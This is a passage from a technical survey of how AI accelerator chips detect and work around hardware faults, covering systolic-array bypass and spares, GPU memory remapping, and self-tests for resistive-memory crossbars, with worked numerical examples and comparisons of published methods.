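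None of these studies retrained a large language model. Such a model runs on many chips at once, so its weights would have to suit all the chips' fault maps, and replacing one chip could require retraining the model again. The 50 per cent figure from 2018 reflects the redundancy of small networks and should not be assumed to hold for today's models. Bypassing only one element removes so few of a large model's weights that the model may not need retraining, but this would need testing.

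### Choosing which weight to lose

Software can choose which weight falls on the bypassed element by swapping rows or columns. If it swaps the columns of the two-by-two example, the top-right element is assigned 1 instead of 2. For the inputs (5, 6), the array then outputs 34 and 18 instead of 34 and 23, so the error falls from 10 to 5. The software can restore the original order of the outputs afterward, or rearrange the next layer's weights once in advance.

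SalvageDNN, which Hanif and Shafique published in 2020, applies this idea to whole networks. It estimates each weight's saliency, or importance to the network's output. *Reduce* (2023) describes the aim as placing the less significant weights on the bypassed elements. Each element holds a different weight in every tile, so the software has to consider all of an element's weights together. The method needs no retraining, but the network still loses some accuracy, and the loss grows with the number of faulty elements.

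### Using a faulty element as it is

A stuck bit does no harm when the correct number has the same value in that position. *Algorithmic Strategies for Sustainable Reuse of Neural Network Accelerators with Permanent Faults* (Ait Alama, Sakpal and colleagues, 2024) uses this to keep faulty elements working without changing the hardware. This requires a more detailed fault map than a bypass does, showing which register or connection is faulty, which bit is stuck, and whether it is stuck at 0 or 1.

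One method swaps rows. If the bit worth 4 in a weight register is stuck at 1, a weight of 2 becomes 6, but a weight of 5 is unaffected because it already has a 1 in that position. The software can put the 5 in that register and swap the corresponding inputs too, since the order in which a column adds its products does not affect an integer sum.

Scaling the weights avoids errors from some stuck bits in floating-point numbers. The top exponent bit is 1 only for numbers with a magnitude of 2 or more. If that bit is stuck at 0, a weight of 3 becomes almost zero. Dividing the column's weights by 4 turns the 3 into 0.75, whose top exponent bit is already 0, and the software then multiplies the column's result by 4.

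If the same bit is stuck at 1, the software can shift the weights instead. Adding 3 to weights between −1 and 1 moves them into the range from 2 to 4, where the bit should be 1. The software then subtracts three times the sum of the inputs from the result to correct for the shift. The shift lowers precision because fewer digits remain for the original weight.

These methods also suit intermittent faults, because the result is correct whether or not the bit is stuck at that moment. Another method, fine-tuning the network with the fault present, relies on the fault behaving consistently. In tests that included AlexNet and VGG16 on ImageNet, accuracy matched or came close to that of a fault-free array. But the methods cover only some stuck-at faults, and the average time overhead was 17.8 per cent.

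*FAQ* (Hanif and Shafique, 2023) applies a similar idea to stuck bits in weight memory. If the bit worth 2 is stuck at 1, a stored 5 becomes 7, an error of 2. Storing 6 instead reduces the error to 1. The fault map must list every stuck memory cell, but the network does not need retraining.

### Spare elements and columns

A spare takes over the faulty part's work, so the array keeps its accuracy and speed until the spares run out. One spare column adds about 0.4 per cent more elements to a 256 by 256 array, plus the switches that connect it. The map only has to show which column is faulty. A second fault in another column would need a second spare.

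*FSA* (Zhao, Wang and Louri) places the spares outside the array, where they can replace any element. The array sets the faulty element's contribution to zero. A re-computing unit reads the same inputs and weights from the buffers at the array's edges, does the missing calculation and puts the result back.

The design works best in an output-stationary array, in which each element keeps the running sum for one output while inputs and weights move past it. A 256 by 256 array takes 1,023 cycles to multiply two 256 by 256 matrices and deliver the results. A re-computing unit needs 256 cycles for each missing output, so it can finish three in that time. By Zhao and colleagues' formulas, 64 units can therefore replace 192 faulty elements without slowing the array, but a 193rd faulty element would cause a delay.

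In a weight-stationary array, the controller also has to search the buffers for the right weight. The paper's formula gives an average of 32,896 cycles for this search, far more than the multiplication takes. Finding one entry in a buffer of 256 should take only about 128 cycles, so the formula may overestimate the search time. The controller could also use the map to determine in advance where to look.

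### Shrinking the array

Without spares, the hardware can skip the whole column containing the fault and treat the array as a smaller one. Zhang and colleagues trace this approach to early work on systolic arrays by Kung and others. Losing one of 256 columns removes about 0.4 per cent of the array, but throughput often falls by more because the software works in whole tiles.

Suppose a layer has 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs. With 256 columns, the outputs fill exactly 16 tiles. With 255 columns, the software needs a 17th tile for the last 16 outputs, and most of that tile is empty. The table compares ways of handling one bad element when this layer processes 4,096 sets of inputs.

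| Response | The map must give | Tiles | Throughput lost | Other cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass the element | Row and column | 256 | 0% | 256 of 16.8 million weights |
| Use a spare column | Column | 256 | 0% | Area of the spare |
| Skip the column | Column | 272 | 5.9% | None |
| Use half the columns | Which half is sound | 512 | 50% | None |
| Remove the chip | Which chip | – | 100% of one chip | A replacement chip |

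A layer with only 256 outputs would slow down much more, because skipping a column would double its tiles from one to two. Software can reduce the waste by packing several layers together. Three layers with the same inputs and 4,096 outputs each together need 49 tiles across instead of 48, a loss of 2 per cent.

### Repeating the work in groups of elements

*FORTALESA* (Cherezova, Jutman and Jenihhin, 2025) proposes an output-stationary array that can trade speed for protection against faults while it runs. In normal mode, each element computes a different output. In a second mode, two elements compute each output. In a third, three elements compute each output and the array uses the majority result, so it can keep running before anyone has located the fault.

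The paired mode cannot determine which element is correct, so it combines their outputs. One version averages them. If one element outputs the correct sum, 10, and the other outputs 14 because of a stuck bit, the result is 12. Another version sets every bit on which the two elements disagree to 0. This turns 14 (1110) and 10 (1010) into 10, which is correct in this example but would be wrong if the correct value were 14 and the bit were stuck at 0.

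Protecting every layer greatly reduces throughput. One version of the third mode uses groups of four elements, three to compute and a fourth to compare their results, so a 256 by 256 array produces only 128 by 128 different outputs at a time. The layer in the table then needs 1,024 tiles, and although each takes slightly less time, throughput falls by 74 per cent. In the paired mode it would fall by 49 per cent. To limit the loss, Cherezova and colleagues run only the more vulnerable layers in the protected modes. This is less suitable for permanent faults than for transient ones, because a permanent fault remains active in the unprotected layers too.

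The added circuits make the array larger and slower even when it has no faults. In a 132 by 132 design, they increased the area by 14 to 26 per cent and lowered the maximum clock speed by 8 to 19 per cent. This permanent slowdown can be greater than that from skipping one column after a fault appears.

### Rewriting one column of a programmable chip

RePAIR, the FPGA system described earlier, stops the whole array while it reloads the configuration memory. Vacca, Cora and Sterpone (2026), in *Never-Stopping Inference*, instead rewrite only the faulty column:

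1. A checksum test identifies the faulty column.
2. The hardware excludes this column and stores the weights it should have processed in a recovery buffer.
3. The other columns continue with the remaining work while the chip rewrites the faulty one.
4. The repaired column rejoins the array at the next operation.
5. After finishing the operations already in the queue, the array processes the work it had skipped.

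| Array | Rewrite one column | Rewrite four columns | Rewrite the whole array |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 by 6 | 0.59 ms | 2.36 ms | 5.86 ms |
| 14 by 14 | 0.79 ms | 3.16 ms | 13.83 ms |
| 22 by 22 | 1.19 ms | 4.76 ms | 21.79 ms |

Rewriting one column of the largest array is about 18 times as fast as rewriting all of it. The paper's claimed thousandfold improvement is in the delay that remains after allowing for the work the other columns do in the meantime. The chip rewrites faulty columns one at a time, so the advantage shrinks as more columns fail. With 19 faulty columns, rewriting the whole array would be quicker.

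The column-by-column design uses 52 per cent more of the FPGA's basic logic blocks than an unprotected array. Like RePAIR, it cannot repair a worn-out transistor. If the fault returned after the rewrite, the system would have to leave the column out permanently or rebuild it in other parts of the chip.

### Memory rows, channels and link lanes

Memory repair is the best-documented form of in-service repair in commercial AI chips. In row remapping, described in the previous section, the map supplies the address of the failing row. NVIDIA notes that switching to a spare row leaves no gap in the memory that software sees, unlike the older method of retiring pages. The repair takes effect only after a GPU reset, which briefly interrupts work.

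NVIDIA's *RMA Policy*, which sets out when a customer may return a GPU, also shows where repair ends. A GPU reports a remapping failure in any of three cases:

- A bank already has eight rows remapped for uncorrectable errors, and another row fails.
- A row that the GPU has already remapped fails again.
- The GPU has used all 512 remappings for uncorrectable errors.

If the company's diagnostic tool confirms the failure, the GPU qualifies for return.

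Some Blackwell GPUs can also replace an entire memory channel with a spare. If a bank has another uncorrectable error after two remappings, the GPU tries to make this swap, even though the bank still has spare rows. NVIDIA's *RAS Repair* describes the same approach for slices of the level-2 cache, the large on-chip memory.

On certain Hopper GPUs, NVIDIA permanently deactivates faulty memory channels by programming fuses during the diagnostic stage before a return. The company says these GPUs then operate normally, which avoids unnecessary returns. This repairs a chip that has been in service, but not while it is running a customer's job.

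For lane repair, the map records which lane is bad, and the link loses no bandwidth if it has a spare. Semiconductor Engineering presents lane repair mainly as a way to improve yield, the share of manufactured chips good enough to sell, but the Synopsys and TSMC demonstration system can also repair lanes in service.

Factory repair and in-service repair can use the same spares, but in-service repair has to handle faults that appear after the chip is sold. A factory can map the working parts once and sell the chip with a guaranteed number of them. Cerebras, for example, includes spare cores in its wafer-sized processors so that manufacturing defects do not ruin the whole wafer. Including spare cores doesn't by itself show that a running system can find a new fault and switch to a spare.

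### Disabling a core or removing the device

If the map can identify the faulty core but not the faulty part within it, the system can switch off the whole core and move its work elsewhere. Tesla did this in service with Dojo. Tom's Hardware reports that Tesla disabled only the cores its background test had identified, and that each die could tolerate a few disabled cores. A die has 354 cores, so disabling one removes about 0.3 per cent of its computing capacity. Tesla later abandoned this wafer-scale project, although Tom's Hardware's *Dojo* page reports that a Dojo 3 processor is in development.

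Disabling a matrix unit removes a larger share of matrix throughput when a chip has only a few large ones. A chip with four equal arrays would lose a quarter of that throughput if one were disabled because of a single bad element.

Removing the whole device requires the least information, since the map only has to identify the chip or machine. Google does this with its TPUs, as described in the first section. Meta's *row_remap* cluster check looks for pending or failed memory repairs. A GPU that has successfully used a spare row can stay in service, one with a pending repair needs a reset, and one with a failed repair may need to be replaced.

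### Repair in place or replace the chip?

Much of the case for replacement comes from large training jobs, in which every chip waits for the slowest. Suppose a repair makes one chip lose a share *s* of its throughput in a job with *n* chips. The whole job then slows down by that share, which wastes as much capacity as *n* × *s* idle chips. Removing the slow chip wastes only one. Keeping it therefore makes sense only if

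*s* < 1/*n*

For the skipped column, *s* is 5.9 per cent, so keeping the repaired chip in a training job with 10,000 chips would waste the capacity of 590. Even in a job with 20 chips, it would waste more than one chip's capacity, so removing the chip would be better. But if each chip answers separate users' requests, keeping the repaired one loses only 5.9 per cent of one chip's capacity. An operator could therefore move it from training to such work.

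A repair that does not slow the chip can still cause problems if it changes the results. A chip with a bypassed element produces slightly different results from an undamaged one, so checks that repeat a calculation on another chip would keep raising alarms. Retraining the model for the damaged chip adds work, because the operator then has to store, test and update a separate version. In a car, the manufacturer may also have to show that every permitted version is safe.

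A repair may need validation even if it leaves the accelerator's results unchanged. NVIDIA's memory-channel repair altered the measurements used in attestation, a check that the hardware and its software are in an approved state. Older drivers did not recognise the repaired GPUs and rejected them. Customers needed newer drivers before these GPUs could pass the check, though the problem was not a security flaw.

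A defect may also spread after it has been repaired. A growing crack or short circuit can affect neighbouring parts that the map lists as sound, so the owner has to keep testing and updating the map. A stable defect is therefore a much better candidate for repair than one that keeps spreading.

Ait Alama and colleagues argue for repairing faulty chips because discarding them is wasteful and some are inaccessible. Discarding a chip because of one bad element in a 256 by 256 array wastes the more than 99.99 per cent of elements that still work. A satellite's owner usually cannot replace a chip, so even an array reduced to half its columns may be worth keeping if the slower accelerator can still finish its work in time.

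## Self-test in accelerators that compute inside memory

Some accelerators multiply numbers inside the memory that holds the weights, using electrical currents instead of digital multipliers. This saves the energy needed to move the weights to a separate array. But the memory cells wear out differently from digital logic, and analog results are slightly wrong even on an undamaged chip. A self-test therefore has to distinguish faults from this normal inaccuracy.

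### How a crossbar multiplies

A crossbar is a grid of wires with a memory cell at each crossing. Each cell stores a weight as its conductance, a measure of how easily current flows through it. Digital-to-analog converters turn the inputs into voltages on the rows. By Ohm's law, the current through a cell is the row's voltage times the cell's conductance. The currents from the cells in a column add up on a shared wire, the bit line, and an analog-to-digital converter turns the total into a number.

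Suppose a crossbar stores the weights 1, 2, 3 and 4 from the first section's two-by-two array as conductances of 10, 20, 30 and 40 microsiemens (µS). The inputs 5 and 6 become 0.05 and 0.06 volts. The first column then carries 0.05×10 + 0.06×30 = 2.3 microamperes (µA), and the second carries 0.05×20 + 0.06×40 = 3.4 µA. These currents represent the correct results, 23 and 34. A conductance cannot be negative, so to represent negative weights, some designs use two cells per weight and subtract one current from the other.

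Most of the tests below are for resistive memory, whose cells have a thin oxide layer between two metal electrodes. Applying a voltage forms a conducting filament through the oxide, which lowers the resistance, and reversing the voltage breaks the filament.

*Device-Aware Diagnosis for Yield Learning in RRAMs*, by Xun, Fieback and colleagues, reports that semiconductor companies are now commercialising resistive memory. Using such memory for computation is harder, and *When Small Variations Become Big Failures* (2026) describes reliability as a fundamental constraint on deployment. The test results below all come from simulations.

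### How the cells and converters fail

Every write changes the filament, so a cell survives only a limited number of writes. *Online Soft Error Tolerance in ReRAM Crossbars for Deep Learning Accelerators* (Khezeli, Zarandi and Cheshmikhani, 2024) puts the typical limit at about a million, with reports of up to a billion. A worn-out cell often gets stuck at a high or low resistance that further writes can't change.

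Manufacturing defects can also leave cells stuck. *NeuroSim V1.5* (2025), a simulator for these accelerators, takes 9 per cent of cells stuck at high resistance and 1.75 per cent at low resistance as realistic upper limits. Wang, Liu and colleagues, in *Fault Tolerance in Neuromorphic Computing Systems*, report that even with 5 per cent of cells faulty, a network's accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 97.8 per cent to between 27 and 60 per cent.

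A cell's conductance can also drift over time, and even reading the cell slowly changes it. Rewriting the cell restores the correct value, so drift is not a permanent fault. But unlike a transient error, it affects every result until the chip corrects it.

The converters can fail too. An offset error adds the same amount to every result, a gain error multiplies every result by the wrong factor, and a non-linear converter is wrong by different amounts at different currents. A faulty converter can therefore make a column of working cells look defective.

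### Separating drift from a stuck cell

Suppose a column has four cells of 40, 30, 20 and 10 µS. A test applies 0.1 volts to every row, which should produce 10 µA. The chip measures 9.2 µA instead. Either all four cells have drifted down by 8 per cent, or the last cell is stuck at 2 µS.

| Measurement | Correct current | All cells drifted by 8% | Last cell stuck at 2 µS |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rows | 10 µA | 9.2 µA | 9.2 µA |
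| First two rows only | 7 µA | 6.44 µA | 7 µA |
| All rows, after scaling the result by 10/9.2 | 10 µA | 10 µA | 10 µA |
| Last row only, after the same scaling | 1 µA | 1 µA | **0.22 µA** |
| All rows, after rewriting the cells (no scaling) | 10 µA | 10 µA | **9.2 µA** |

Scaling the column's output corrects uniform drift for every input. With the stuck cell, scaling makes the column pass the original test, but real inputs still give wrong results. A chip that recalibrates itself should therefore retest with different inputs. Rewriting the cells and repeating the test also distinguishes drift from a stuck cell, as long as the converter works.

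Real cells drift by different amounts, so a single scaling factor may not correct them all. Rewriting can correct each cell individually, but each rewrite wears the cell.

### Comparing column sums and adding checksum columns

Khezeli and colleagues use a test like the one in the example. When the chip loads the weights, it stores the lowest four bits of the result each column should give with the maximum voltage on every row. Before every multiplication, it measures each column's result at that voltage and rewrites any column whose lowest four bits differ from the stored ones.

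The simulations ran the linear layers of three small image networks on 128 by 128 crossbars with 8-bit converters. Accuracy stayed close to that of a fault-free system. The four stored bits take up half the space of the full result, but they cannot be used to detect errors that are multiples of 16 steps.

The method could wear out a column that contains a stuck cell. Rewriting doesn't repair the cell, so the test may fail again before the next multiplication and trigger another rewrite. After a million multiplications, the working cells in the column could have used up a million writes. A safer controller would stop rewriting after one or two attempts and record the column in a fault map.

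Checksum columns instead check the application's own results, like the row check described earlier. One column of the crossbar holds the sum of the weights in each row. A second can hold the same sums with each weight multiplied by its column number. If the output of column 3 is wrong by 4, the first checksum differs by 4 and the second by 12, and 12 / 4 = 3 identifies the column.

*Fault Tolerance for RRAM-Based Matrix Operations*, by Liu, Xia and colleagues, combines checksums with test inputs that help to locate the faulty row. In their simulation, a small classifier with 5 per cent of its cells faulty was almost as accurate as a fault-free one. The method needs extra columns and extra cycles for the test inputs, and the checksum cells can also be faulty.

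Khezeli and colleagues compared their own method with three earlier error-correcting schemes for a 128 by 128 crossbar.

| Method | Added area (µm²) | Delay (ns) | Power (mW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checksums with majority voting | 15,830 | 2.2 | 18.4 |
| Checksums with a Hamming code | 13,954 | 3.0 | 11.8 |
| Error-correcting code for blocks of columns | 29,593 | 7.0 | 15.0 |
| Stored column sums | 2,161 | 20.2 | 0.7 |

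They call the increase in delay negligible, but it is three to nine times that of the other methods. A test before every multiplication also occupies the crossbar for an extra cycle each time.

### Testing during training

Training wears out resistive memory much faster than inference does because it keeps rewriting the weights. Wang and colleagues give the example of ResNet-50, an image network that needs about 500,000 training steps. Cells that survive five million writes could train it only about ten times.

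*Fault-Tolerant Training with On-Line Fault Detection for RRAM-Based Neural Computing Systems* (Xia et al., 2017) introduced a test that runs during training. The chip reads the stored values, writes a small change to the cells, checks whether the outputs change as expected, and restores the original values. For example, if four cells hold 2, 5, 7 and 3, their sum is 17, and adding 1 to each should give 21. If the sum is 20, one cell has not responded.

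Wang and colleagues say this is more than 14 times as fast as an older method that uses leakage currents between neighbouring cells. With faulty cells, the complete system raised accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, from 37 to 83 per cent. Detection was only partly responsible for that gain, because the system also skipped small weight updates to reduce writing and placed zero weights on cells that were stuck at 0.

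A later system, Remap-D, only estimates how many cells in each crossbar are stuck. Tung, Joardar and colleagues, in *Dynamic Task Remapping for Reliable CNN Training on ReRAM Crossbars*, describe a test that runs after each epoch, or pass through the training data:

1. The chip writes 0 to every cell, one row at a time.
2. It applies a voltage to all the rows. Sound cells conduct very little, so a large current in a column comes from cells stuck at 1.
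3. It writes 1 to every cell and measures again. This time, a low current indicates cells stuck at 0.

For a 128 by 128 crossbar, this takes 260 cycles, or 26 microseconds. If a crossbar has too many stuck cells, the system swaps its task for a less fault-sensitive one from a healthier crossbar. It needs no spare crossbars or map of individual cells.

The researchers simulated six image networks for 50 epochs each. After every epoch, 0.5 per cent of the cells in 1 per cent of the crossbars failed. Accuracy fell by less than 1 per cent on average. Testing added 0.13 per cent to the training time, and the test circuit added 0.61 per cent to the area. The test relies on working converters, so a faulty converter could make a crossbar seem to have many stuck cells.

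### From many test images to one

Another approach runs chosen images through the whole network and looks for unexpected outputs. *Structural Testing of a RRAM-based AI Accelerator Core* (Serlis, Xun and colleagues, 2025) compares two such methods. One uses 1,100 images, takes 0.11 seconds and has a reported coverage of 93 per cent. The other uses 300 images, takes 0.03 seconds and has a reported coverage of 84 per cent.

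Ahmed and Tahoori (2023), in *One-Shot Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks Based on Distribution Shift Detection*, reduce the set to a single image. They adjust its pixels until the outputs of the fault-free network have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The chip later runs the same image and calculates the mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of its outputs. It then measures how far they have moved:

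*D* = ln(1/*σ*) + (*σ*² + *μ*²)/2 − 1/2

For the fault-free network, *D* is 0. If the mean has moved to 0.1 and the standard deviation to 1.2, *D* is about 0.043. The chip reports a fault if *D* exceeds a threshold. The experiments used thresholds from 0.0000001 to 0.0001.

They simulated 1,000 faulty versions of each network at each fault level. The networks included six for ImageNet photographs, with up to 201 layers. In the ImageNet networks, the test detected every version with random variation in the weights. For most of them, it also detected every version with 0.05 per cent or more of the bits wrong, but it missed a few at lower rates.

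This 100 per cent coverage is the share of faulty networks detected, not the share of individual faults. ResNet-18 has 11.7 million weights of 8 bits each, so 0.05 per cent of its bits is about 47,000 wrong bits, and the result does not show that the test would detect one stuck cell.

Lowering the threshold reduced the number of missed networks, but it could cause false alarms. Every analog chip varies a little, so a very low threshold might reject all of them. The method also needs at least about 20 output classes to estimate the mean and standard deviation reliably, and the simulations assumed that the converters worked correctly.

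Ahmed and Tahoori say the image takes about 12 kilobytes to store, which matches a 32 by 32 colour image with 32-bit values. A 224 by 224 image, a common size for ImageNet networks, would take about 600 kilobytes, much less than a large image set needs.

Their follow-up, *Few-Shot Testing* (2024), deals with networks that have few outputs. Each pixel of the test image is a probability distribution, so the chip can draw several slightly different images. A network with at least 100 outputs needs only one image. The chip measures the spread of the outputs, which tends to grow as faults accumulate. If the spread is too large, the system recalibrates or retrains the network and repeats the test. If the network fails again, the hardware may need to be replaced.

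More recent work also uses uncertainty to decide whether to trust each result. *RACE-AIMC* (2026) measures a group of analog accelerators in advance, selects one, and sets a confidence threshold for it. In use, the system accepts confident answers and sends the others to a fallback. This can limit the harm from an inaccurate chip, but it is not a self-test. If the chip drifts after the measurements, the threshold may no longer suit it. *Uncertainty-triggered wake-up enables energy-efficient, error-resilient edge AI with memristor front ends* (2026) also uses uncertainty as a trigger.

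### Testing cells and converters together

Most of these tests assume that the converters work correctly. Serlis, Xun and colleagues (2025) looked for inputs and weights that expose defects in both the cells and the converters, in *Combined Array and ADC Structural Test for RRAM-based Multiply-and-Accumulate Circuits*. They simulated breaks and short circuits of different strengths, then used an optimisation program to find short test sequences. They call the test structural because it is derived from circuit defects, but it runs as ordinary multiplications, without scan chains.

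| Writes per cell | Multiplications per cell | Time for a 128 by 128 array | Defect coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.05 s | 91.3% |
| 1 | 6 | 0.21 s | 94.6% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.86 s | 93% |

Writing takes 20 times as long as reading in this design, so the number of writes largely determines the test time. The version with no writes works only if every cell pair already holds the weight +1. In service, the chip would have to write these weights before the test and restore the network's weights afterward, which adds up to two writes per cell.

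### Using the least noisy bit lines for the most important bits

A chip can also use test results to reduce the effect of noise without repairing any cells. *Built-in Self-Test and Built-in Self-Repair Strategies Without Golden Signature* (Tsai, Ting and colleagues, DATE conference, 2023) describes a scheme for crossbars that store each bit of a weight on a separate bit line. With 8-bit weights, a one-step error changes the result by 128 on the top bit's line but by only 1 on the lowest bit's line.

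The test measures the noise on each line without stored answers. It splits the inputs into two parts, multiplies each part separately, and checks whether the two results add up to the result for the whole. For example, if a bit line has two cells that both hold 1 and the inputs are 5 and 6, the correct sum is 11. The test might split the inputs into (4, 2) and (1, 4), which should give 6 and 5. If the line returns 11 for the whole but 7 and 5 for the parts, the difference is 1. The test adds up such differences over 100 rounds with random inputs and weights, then ranks the lines.

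The repair assigns the least noisy lines to the highest bits. It also lowers the converter's range by one, so that it runs from −1 to 254 instead of 0 to 255. Without this shift, the converter turns small negative values into zero but keeps small positive ones, so the noise does not average out.

In simulations, noise with a standard deviation of at most 0.35 converter steps lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 77.7 to 17.7 per cent. Shifting the range and assigning the two least noisy lines to the top two bits brought accuracy to within 1 per cent of a noise-free chip's. The test circuits took up 0.9 per cent of the accelerator's area and the repair circuits 2.2 per cent.

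The test cannot replace a search for stuck cells. If the second cell in the example is stuck at 0, the line returns 5, 4 and 1. These results are wrong, but 4 and 1 still add up to 5. Tsai and colleagues leave such faults to ordinary memory tests.

The scheme runs once, when the chip is made, so it does not track later changes in noise. In principle, the same check could run in service with the network's own weights, because the two parts should add up whatever weights the cells hold. This would also avoid writing random weights to the cells.

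### Does testing by writing wear out the memory?

Tests that write to the cells add to their wear, but Remap-D argues that its two extra writes per epoch are negligible compared with the writes that training already needs. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so an epoch with batches of 128 updates the weights 391 times. Two more writes add about 0.5 per cent.

This argument does not apply to inference, where the chip may load its weights once and use them for years. Suppose a test writes 0 and 1 to every cell and then restores the weight, and each cell survives a million writes.

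| Time between tests | Writes per cell per year | Time until testing alone wears out the cells |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 1,095 | 913 years |
| One hour | 26,280 | 38 years |
| One minute | 1.6 million | 7.6 months |
| One second | 95 million | 4 days |

A daily test that writes to the memory cells is harmless, but running one every minute would ruin the chip within a year. A chip that needs frequent tests should use ones that only read the cells, such as checking column sums or running a single test image, and write to the cells only after one of these tests fails. Reading also disturbs the cells slightly, but rewriting them can correct the resulting drift.

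*Online Fault Detection and Diagnosis in RRAM* describes a read circuit that compares a cell with several reference levels, instead of one, in a single read. This could give earlier warning by revealing a cell that has drifted towards the wrong value but has not yet reached it. When the chip rewrites drifted cells, it can read them back to check for stuck ones, which requires no additional writes.
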